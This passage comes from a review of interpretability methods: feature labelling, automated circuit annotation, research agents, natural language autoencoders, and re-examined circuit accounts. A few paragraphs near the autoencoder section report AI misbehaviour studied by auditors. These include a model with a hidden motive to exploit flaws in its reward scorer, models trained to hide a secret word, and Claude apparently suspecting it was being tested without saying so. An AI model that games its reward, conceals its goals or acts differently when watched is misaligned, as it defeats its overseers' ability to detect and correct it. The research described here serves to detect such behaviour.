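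These are faults in the test, and they may affect good and bad labels alike. A score of 0.84 alone does not show how much the label contributed. A tool that prints scores should also print the best score from a rule that ignores the label and the score with another feature's label substituted, both computed on the same passages. Chen also worked out a fix for fuzzing. If the software copies the pattern of highlights from active passages to inactive ones, a rule that sees only the highlights can score no better than 0.5 on average. Nobody has yet built a test set this way.

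### Is the label or the feature at fault?

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool to help experts separate the two kinds of fault. For each of 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B, the tool shows activating examples, labels from three language models and three scores per label. The expert compares pairs of features with similar directions, then judges whether the labels fit the examples and, where they don't, decides what went wrong. A classifier then extends the expert's judgements on a small sample to the remaining features.

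Three experts tried it for about two hours each. The last column shows the range of their results after the classifier filled in the rest.

| Category | What the expert finds | Where the fault lies | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels fit the examples | No fault found | 45–51% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared spelling or word part | Label | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | Label | 1.5–4.5% |
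| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Feature | 43–46% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Feature | 0.1–0.3% |

People can't detect incoherent splitting by looking at one feature at a time. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while another was active only on "state". Each had a label that fitted its own examples. It became clear that the first feature covered "sta" words except "state" only when an expert saw the two side by side. A reader who saw only the first label would expect the feature to be active on "state" too. The experts caught less than half of the splits in a later reference set, so this fault is probably more common than the table suggests.

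All three experts saw noisy features as the main problem. If they are right, better prompts for the labelling model would fix only a small share of the failures, and most of the work would have to go into training better dictionaries. Some of these features, like the reputation feature in Gemma, may have a clear effect on the model's output but no simple pattern in its input. Kim and colleagues accept that such features may need their own category. A labelling model will usually write a label even when there is no pattern. In one of the randomised Pythia models, for example, a feature active on the letters "lat" got a label that began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". A tool that could display "no clear pattern found" would mislead fewer people.

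The experts caught noisy features that automatic measures missed. Kim and colleagues compared the experts with a rule that used only fixed thresholds for the scores and for the similarity between features. They tested both on 233 reference features that Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers had classified. The rule identified 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts identified between 67% and 87%.

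Across all five categories, though, each expert's results were barely better than the rule's. The rule had a macro-F1 of 0.36, and the experts' results had between 0.37 and 0.41. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives every category equal weight. Scores were between 0.60 and 0.65 on the features that experts had judged themselves, but only between 0.23 and 0.29 on those left to the classifier. The percentages in the table are rough because they come mostly from the classifier. Pooling the three experts' judgements raised the score to 0.62, mainly because a person had then judged more of the reference features.

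Reading a label before the examples can lead the person checking it to reject a correct label. One of the three experts first read the phrases that the three labelling models agreed on, then looked at the examples. For one feature the phrase was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the examples expressed it in other words, such as "citation omitted", and the expert reversed the decision. The same happened with two more features, again because the expert took the wording too literally. The other two experts usually formed their own idea from the examples first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such reversals from them. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but Kim and colleagues recommend showing the examples before the label.

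## What happens when a language model writes the circuit account?

Feature labels are the first part of a circuit account. Someone still has to decide which features belong together, what each group does and how the groups produce the output. This takes a researcher one to two hours per attribution graph. Language models can now do this part too, but errors they make in the labels can spread through the whole account.

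### Grouping the features of a graph

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, annotate graphs from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five activating examples and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then groups the features in three stages:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, names some supernodes and sorts the features into them, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
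2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds each to a supernode, starts a new one (rarely) or leaves the feature out.
3. It drops irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

Patel, Zhang and Hu compared these supernodes with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a judge model read a supernode's description and had to pick the feature out of ten that belonged to that supernode. In the other, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

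| Who grouped the features | Correct feature | Correct passages | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 82% | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features only | 81% | 82% | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93% | 83% | 208 |
| Random grouping | 22% | 55% | – |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini because it grouped features by comparing their descriptions, and the judge also works from feature descriptions. People sometimes group features that look different but do the same job on a prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they put a feature for Texas landmarks under "say Austin". The second test uses text instead, and the difference almost disappears. Neither test compares the names that people and GPT-5 mini gave their supernodes, because a language model wrote new descriptions for all the supernodes.

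They also tried 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. GPT-5 mini found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of the graphs. It missed the relevant features in two, and the remaining graph had none. Doubling the activity of these supernodes made the correct answer more likely, and setting it to zero made that answer less likely.

The steering results are good evidence that the supernodes matter, but the 97 is weaker evidence that GPT-5 mini can discover a mechanism. GPT-5 mini had the question and Gemma's top three answers, so it could have inferred that Texas was the middle step without using the features. A person annotating the graph is open to the same confirmation bias. GPT-5 mini did not invent a middle step in the one graph that lacked it, but one graph is a very small test. Researchers could delete the middle-step features from many graphs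 and count how often GPT-5 mini still reports one.

On arithmetic, GPT-5 mini's labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about. The model has to group the features mostly by subject matter because it doesn't receive their layers, their positions in the prompt or the connections between them.

Cheap annotation also lets researchers search for behaviour nobody has thought to look for. Patel, Zhang and Hu annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, then read the top ten themselves and found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When they let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which they take as a sign of planning. But many rivers have a "North Fork", so the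 features might reflect a simple association. An intervention like the one on the "rabbit" couplet could help distinguish planning from association. Two leads from 1,000 graphs is a low yield, but annotating the graphs probably cost around $50, whereas doing it by hand would have taken at least 1,000 hours.

#### Grouping by behaviour

Other methods group features by how they behave instead of how a language model describes them. Birardi and Paulo assign each feature one of four roles based on how it responds to their extra prompts. A feature can represent one word, a family of related words or a relationship, or it can push the model to say a word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Fixed thresholds determine the roles, so a reader can see why a feature is in a group and change the rule.

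On the Dallas graph, this put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes. To test whether the supernodes could change an answer, Birardi and Paulo took a question about a city in another state, suppressed that question's supernodes, amplified those from the Dallas graph and checked whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with their supernodes and for 38 with the human-made ones. Random features from the same layers never worked, and features chosen only by influence worked for at most six states.

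The near-tie with people applies to only half of each swap, because people had annotated only the Dallas graph and the features to suppress always came from the automatic method. A swap also counted as a success if any of several combinations of supernodes and strengths worked, though the controls had similar freedom. Birardi and Paulo succeeded 73% of the time when they swapped every pair of states, but only 19% of the time on questions about who painted a famous picture.

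*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by attribution. It estimates how much each word of the prompt contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. It then measures how similar two neurons are on each set of contributions, sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two, which is low unless both are high. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore rarely end up in the same group. A person still chooses the number of groups.

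A language model then labels the groups, and a second model tries to predict the attributions from the labels. On eight groups from a human-made Dallas circuit, the machine labels scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for an expert's labels. But Arora and colleagues used the same score to pick the best of 20 machine labels for each group, which gave the machine labels an advantage.

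Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. A user in a hurry has five pills left over and can't remember which to take, and the model may recommend taking all five. Without steering, 28% of its answers were harmful. They steered the model by switching off or doubling five groups of neurons, and collected 50 answers each time.

| Machine-written label | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
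|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

The first group behaved as its label suggests. However, switching off the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled the share of harmful answers, and switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated them, the opposite of what those labels suggest. Arora and colleagues suspect that the last group helps the model follow instructions in general. The mismatches may arise because the labels describe effects on the first word of the answer, while the harm depends on the whole answer. Anyone who used the labels alone to decide which neurons to suppress could have made the model more dangerous.

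### Agents that run their own experiments

A research agent is a language model that chooses experiments, runs them with software tools and uses the results to choose the next ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits whose components researchers had already located. Most of these components were attention heads, the units that carry information between token positions.

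The agent studies one component at a time. It can see which tokens a head reads from, list the words that the component's output makes more likely, or replace that output with one from another prompt. After each round it writes three to five hypotheses and decides what to test next. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions.

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits with published accounts. GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a description from the original paper. The agent was competitive with the experts, though its accounts usually did not match theirs perfectly. But a one-shot baseline did about as well, in which Claude described each component in a single pass from a fixed set of results and could not run further experiments. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or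 the comparison with published accounts couldn't detect what they added.

The published accounts were an imperfect standard, since an agent could lose marks for describing a head more accurately than they did. One account labelled a head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it reads from the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might attend to the previous token more reliably on the task that the original researchers studied, but the label isn't limited to that task.

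#### Did the agent work it out or remember it?

Claude could also recall at least one of the answers without running any experiments. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit, it listed individual heads by number and described what they do. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of recalling the circuit too.

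Claude's knowledge of the paper's findings would have been easy to miss. While analysing the circuit, Claude did not say that it recognised the task, and its answers were imperfect. Most of its descriptions also avoided the original paper's terms, although the one-shot version once called a head a "name mover", as the paper does. For another circuit, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the findings but could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone.

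Haklay and colleagues mixed the real experimental results with shuffled ones to test how much the experiments mattered. Accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Claude therefore can't have relied only on memory, since the noise would then have made no difference. Below 70%, it may have been relying on memory or recognising the real pattern despite the noise.

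Haklay and colleagues propose a different measure that does not need a published account. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model's output. They separately exchange the weights that determine where each head reads from and the weights that determine what it writes, and define the distance between the heads as

d = ½ · (√J_read + √J_write)

where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities change. It is zero if they don't change at all. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The head's score is

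(b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A negative score means the head is more interchangeable with another group than with its own.

Across five of the circuits, the experts' groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groupings fell in between, from −0.13 to 0.07. On a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's best run and the one-shot baseline's best run both scored 0.30, while the published grouping scored 0.16.

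A model can score well on this measure by repeating a published account only if that account groups the heads correctly. However, the measure doesn't score the descriptions, so an account that grouped every head correctly but got all their functions wrong would score as well as a completely accurate one. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

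In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoid the memory problem by using 84 small models whose circuits implement known programs, such as counting or sorting. The program determines the correct role of each component. They tested an agent with four different language models. The best result for assigning components to one of five roles was 79%, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The best result for describing the overall task was 83%.

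The agents did worse at explaining in words what each component does, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1. They saw examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs, so they could often infer the task without understanding the components. A correct summary of what a circuit does is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the account is right.

The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fit their observations. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, because they wrote incomplete plans, ran code that crashed or never settled on an answer. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code ran without errors, compared with 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Newer models may do better at this, but their training data is more likely to include the published accounts of well-known circuits.

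### Translating activations into prose

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences about an activation without using features or a graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model they want to study and train them as a pair. In each training step:

1. They take an activation h from the original model, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
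2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖². They also adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to smaller errors more likely.

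They report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is always exactly right.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on text by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. This first step gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style.

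The explanations helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The researchers also repeated the couplet experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making matching edits throughout an explanation. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited explanations into activations. Steering the model with the difference changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

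Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that, unlike older tools, the method does "speak for itself", but warns that its explanations can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the risks in more detail. The training objective does not require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The verbaliser is itself a black box, and it could make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. For the couplet, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text.

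They advise readers to look for themes instead of relying on single claims, to give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and to confirm findings by other methods. Their evidence for the first two rules comes from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. They don't know whether these rules also work for claims about the model's reasoning.

#### Why reconstruction does not prove the prose true

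In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, except that they started it from descriptions in which Claude had been told to make every statement about the text false. It reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of one that started from honest descriptions. Yet 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, meaning that they did not fit the text. Even in the honest version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

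In another version, they added a call for the destruction of Carthage to the end of each of Claude's descriptions. The autoencoder dropped this sentence within 100 training steps, probably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore removes useless text but can keep false text that helps the reconstructor. The scores may have been high partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the passage's last word correctly. An autoencoder that wrote only about the end of the passage reached 0.67.

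Zhang and Turner used a small, older model and little training data. They cite much better figures for Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6: 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of its claims about named things and 24% of its claims about details. Its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was lower than theirs, at 0.61.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that explanations can be useful even when most of their claims are unsupported. They examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. But the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the explanations' claims. These figures somewhat overstate the errors, because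 a correct claim about, for instance, a planned rhyme would also count as unsupported. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in Claude models.

Lek and colleagues also show mathematically that training can fail to reward a true statement. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation, the smallest average error the reconstructor can achieve is

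2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four is zero, so the error is 2. The true explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the error is still 2. An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, so knowing that the activation is horizontal helps. In three models, this kept much of the explanations' usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, although it still does not reward truth directly.

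Šekrst and Geld (2026) generalize the objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine an explanation saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If someone then replaced the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only if the new wording changed the reconstruction. By contrast, the Dallas account predicted what would happen when researchers replaced "Texas" with "California", and that prediction could have failed.

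An early result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits this argument. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev did not take this as evidence "that the descriptions are good". Testing claims separately doesn't fully solve the problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much reconstruction worsens when a single claim is reversed, and notes that this effect can depend on the claim's wording even when the claim is false.

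Šekrst and Geld are right about the reconstruction score, but there is other evidence for these autoencoders. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied one to models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They verbalised the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. Because they knew the secret words, they could tell when the method failed.

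Such checks are hardest for the hidden beliefs that auditors most want to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in the explanations that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it did not say so. These signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards this suspicion, and tended to become rarer when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation would change in the same way if it only registered how artificial a prompt looked. The experiments are evidence that the autoencoder detects something related to testing, but not that it detects a belief.

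Explanations can also leave out what matters. Anthropic gave AI auditors a model with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those without one. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer often described the model's individual quirks but not the motive behind them. The forum post *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* points out that trying many layers is expensive because each needs a separately trained autoencoder. Even the auditors with an autoencoder missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts, so an explanation that mentions nothing suspicious is poor evidence that a model is safe.

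## Which published circuit accounts were later revised, and why?

People also make mistakes when they write circuit accounts. Researchers have re-examined several well-known accounts using new tools, different inputs or a competing explanation. They found one probably wrong, others incomplete, and others true only of certain models. The five cases here were chosen because someone revised them, so they can't be used to estimate how often accounts are wrong. The Dallas account held up when outsiders tested it, but nobody knows how many others would.

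### The car among the dog neurons

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described circuits in InceptionV1, an early network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its neurons detected cars by combining the outputs of earlier neurons for parts such as windows and wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to go to several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

Olah and colleagues concluded that the network saved space by storing "car" as a pattern of activity across dog neurons. A later layer could recover it because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same part of a photograph. The researchers called this superposition, and it became a main reason for studying features instead of neurons.

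They read the strengths of the connections between neurons directly from the network. To find out what each neuron detected, they used feature visualizations, which are images that an algorithm adjusts until they activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The images for these neurons looked like dogs. The paper showed only one circuit of this kind. Cammarata writes that it is the only one he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

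If the network stores the car in the dog neurons for later use, some neuron in a later layer must respond to the particular pattern that represents it. In October 2026, Cammarata reported that "nothing reads that combination" and withdrew the account.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. AI agents traced how changes in the neurons affected later layers and ablated parts of the circuit to see what changed. The supposed dog neurons turned out to detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. The car signal passes through these neurons and then on to separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs.

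The images had shown dogs because InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars. An algorithm searching for the strongest activation tended to move towards images of dogs and stay there, whatever the neuron's function.

Cammarata found a similar mistake in the account of the period's best-known single neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron detects V shapes, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports. Jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat activate it too, and round objects push its activation in the opposite direction.

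His team also tested superposition more directly. They cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of space, this one should have done so. But the team judged all 10 neurons interpretable, with each covering a broader category. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

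That result concerns one layer of one image network. Superposition does occur in tiny networks that researchers built to study it, so the idea doesn't depend on the car circuit. But the car circuit was the original evidence that a real network used superposition, and that account of the network is probably wrong. The connections between the neurons were real, but the "dog" label was too narrow, and the idea that the network stored car information in those neurons for later use was an inference from that label. The new reading comes from Cammarata's own team, and neither Olah nor the paper's other authors appear to have replied in public.

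### The heads that make the right name less likely

The Mary-and-John sentence, in which GPT-2 small has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues explained the model's answer with a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads. The main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
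2. Other heads use this information to stop later heads from attending to "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the account by replacing the outputs of all but the 26 heads with averages taken from different prompts. The model's score for "Mary" still exceeded its score for "John" by 87% of the original margin.

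"Interpretability in the Wild" reports two findings that did not fit the simple version of its circuit. Switching off the name movers reduced the logit difference by only about 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, made up for the loss. Two more heads, called negative name movers, attended to "Mary" and made it *less* likely. The paper suggests that these heads might help the model hedge, since a less confident model has a lower loss when it is wrong.

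*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the two negative heads on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function, not specific to names. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again, and the head lowers its score. The paper estimates that this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

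Copy suppression also explains some of the apparent backup. Suppose the name movers add 5 points to the score for "Mary", and the negative head then subtracts 2. Switching off the name movers removes the 5 points, but it also removes the prediction that the negative head was suppressing, so the 2 points come back. The total falls by 3 instead of 5. The negative head has only stopped subtracting, but the smaller drop makes it look as though another head has taken over. McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression explains 39% of the model's recovery on this task. The rest has other causes, which may include real backups.

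In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit's algorithm, "find the repeated name and output the other one", on prompts where it should fail, such as sentences in which both names appear twice. The circuit still worked well, using the same heads with some additional connections between them. The original account was therefore more accurate about the circuit's parts than about the procedure they carry out.

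The 2022 account was therefore incomplete. "Negative name mover" accurately describes what the head does on sentences like the one about Mary and John, but a reader who takes the label as a full description will wrongly expect the head to do nothing in a text without names. Haklay and colleagues found the same kind of problem with the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M. Researchers had named these heads after studying them on one narrow kind of prompt.

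### One comparison or many small rules?

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced this to attention heads that carry the start year to the end of the sentence and to MLPs in the last few layers. Neurons in those MLPs promote years after the start year and suppress earlier ones. Hanna, Liu and Variengien chose the neurons by combining results from many prompts, and charted each neuron's effect for every pair of start and end years, which showed a fairly clean boundary that moved with the start year. They concluded that GPT-2 uses a complex but general mechanism that other tasks also activate.

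In 2025, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* returned to the task with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features. The researchers built an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten likeliest outputs, they took the 16 features with the most influence. They then ran these features on about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years, and calculated each feature's effect on each possible end year t:

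effect(f, t) = (a · Σ dᵢ) · uₜ

Here, a is the feature's activation, the dᵢ are the directions it writes to its own layer and each later layer, and uₜ is the direction that raises the score for year t. A positive effect raises that score and a negative effect lowers it.

They picked out features with especially clear or interesting patterns. Some of these looked less like a comparison than like rules for particular numbers:

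| Feature | Start years where it has an effect | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Little dependence on the start year | Mostly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Close to 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Small numbers, including wrong answers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |
| 475549 | Some years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 |

The first feature promotes 62 even when the start year is 90, so it isn't comparing the two numbers. It also had the most influence on the output "18". The second feature behaves like a comparison, but only over a narrow range, and Goodfire suggests that similar features may cover other ranges. In ordinary text, the parity feature, 399423, is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". The researchers interpret it as a general feature for opposites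 that happens to treat odd and even as a pair.

The features suggest that GPT-2 combines many partial rules, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use a lookup table to add 36 and 59. But a sparse dictionary can split a smooth computation into a table of separate entries, for example when digits are arranged on a circle. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied neurons, which are part of GPT-2 itself, and their charts showed a cleaner pattern.

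Goodfire's choice of prompt may also have shaped the result. Searching for influential features on a sentence about 1711 can turn up features that matter only when the start year is 11. The researchers acknowledge that combining many prompts might produce a cleaner circuit. They also found that a feature's charts and its activating examples sometimes didn't match. Feature 349410 affects the output only when the start year is 11, yet its examples include timestamps, dates and technical specifications with many other numbers. They don't know why, though one possible reason is that the calculation ignores how features interact.

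Goodfire's results raise the possibility that the 2023 account is too simple, but they do not refute it. Comparing charts of different units cannot settle the question, but researchers could test the rules' predictions directly on GPT-2. If the parity feature matters, GPT-2 should give even years more probability after an odd start year than after an even one, and suppressing the feature should reduce this preference.

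### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

Modular addition, written a + b (mod n), gives the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and researchers can check every possible input, so it is a good task for comparing circuit accounts.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They concluded that it adds angles. Let k = 2πf/n, where f is a whole number called the frequency. The account, now known as the "clock", has three steps:

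1. The network places the two numbers on a circle, at (cos ka, sin ka) and (cos kb, sin kb).
2. It multiplies these coordinates together, using the same identities as the helix account of addition, to get the point at angle k(a + b).
3. It scores each possible answer c by how closely the angle kc matches:

score(c) = cos k(a + b − c)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. In the 12-hour example with f = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of the number 2.

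The evidence was unusually strong. The network's weights and activations repeated at a few frequencies. Removing those frequencies destroyed its performance, while removing everything else did not.

#### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues then trained similar networks and found that many did something else. Their paper, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), describes a second algorithm that also puts numbers on a circle but does not multiply their coordinates. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out its steps for a network whose attention is constant, meaning that it always gives the two numbers equal weight:

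1. The network places a and b on the circle, as in the clock.
2. It averages the two points. With m = k(a + b)/2, the angle halfway between them, and r = cos(k(a − b)/2), the average is

½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = r · (cos m, sin m)

3. The MLP doubles the angle m and drops the sign of r:

|r| · (cos 2m, sin 2m)

4. The network scores each possible answer c. Since 2m = k(a + b), the result is

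score(c) = |r| · cos k(a + b − c)

For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, the average of the two points lies at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

The two formulas for the score differ only in the factor |r|, which depends on how far apart the numbers are. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but 0 for 8 and 2, which sit opposite each other. The average of 8 and 2 is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double, so a pizza network gives every possible answer a score of 0 at that frequency. Unlike a clock network, it has to rely on other frequencies, at which the two numbers are not opposite.

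Researchers can tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the network's scores depend on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues developed measures to distinguish the algorithms and applied these measures to networks with different widths and attention strengths. Small changes in these settings could abruptly switch a network from one algorithm to the other. Many networks also ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used methods that didn't involve a circle.

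Zhong and colleagues had confirmed step 3 by running the MLP on every possible input, which shows that it doubles the angle but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains this as numerical integration. Each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, and each has a preferred angle φ. If the average points at angle θ, then

∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) · cos 2φ dφ = ⅔ · cos 2θ

where the integral runs once round the circle. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under this curve, so together they come close to the exact integral. The equation also accounts for the absolute value in step 3. When r is negative, the average points in the opposite direction, 180 degrees away. Doubling turns that into 360 degrees, which makes no difference.

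The clock account was right about the kind of network Nanda and colleagues studied, but it does not describe how networks in general learn modular addition. Anyone who relied on the periodic weights alone would have been misled, because a rival algorithm also uses circles. Researchers needed that rival hypothesis to see what else to measure.

#### Are they the same algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem reduces 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock to two easier sums. Divided by 3, 8 and 6 leave remainders of 2 and 0, so the answer must leave 2, which makes it 2, 5, 8 or 11. Divided by 4, they leave 0 and 2, so the answer must again leave 2, which makes it 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number on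 both lists.

Each of these lists is a coset, or a set of evenly spaced numbers. A network can narrow down the answer in the same way, with one frequency for each list. The paper examined a group of neurons with frequency 15 in a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, which adds modulo 59. The spacing for that frequency is 59 ÷ 15, or about 3.93. A neuron that was strongly active for some number was also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. These numbers form only an approximate coset, because 59 is prime and has no exact cosets of this kind.

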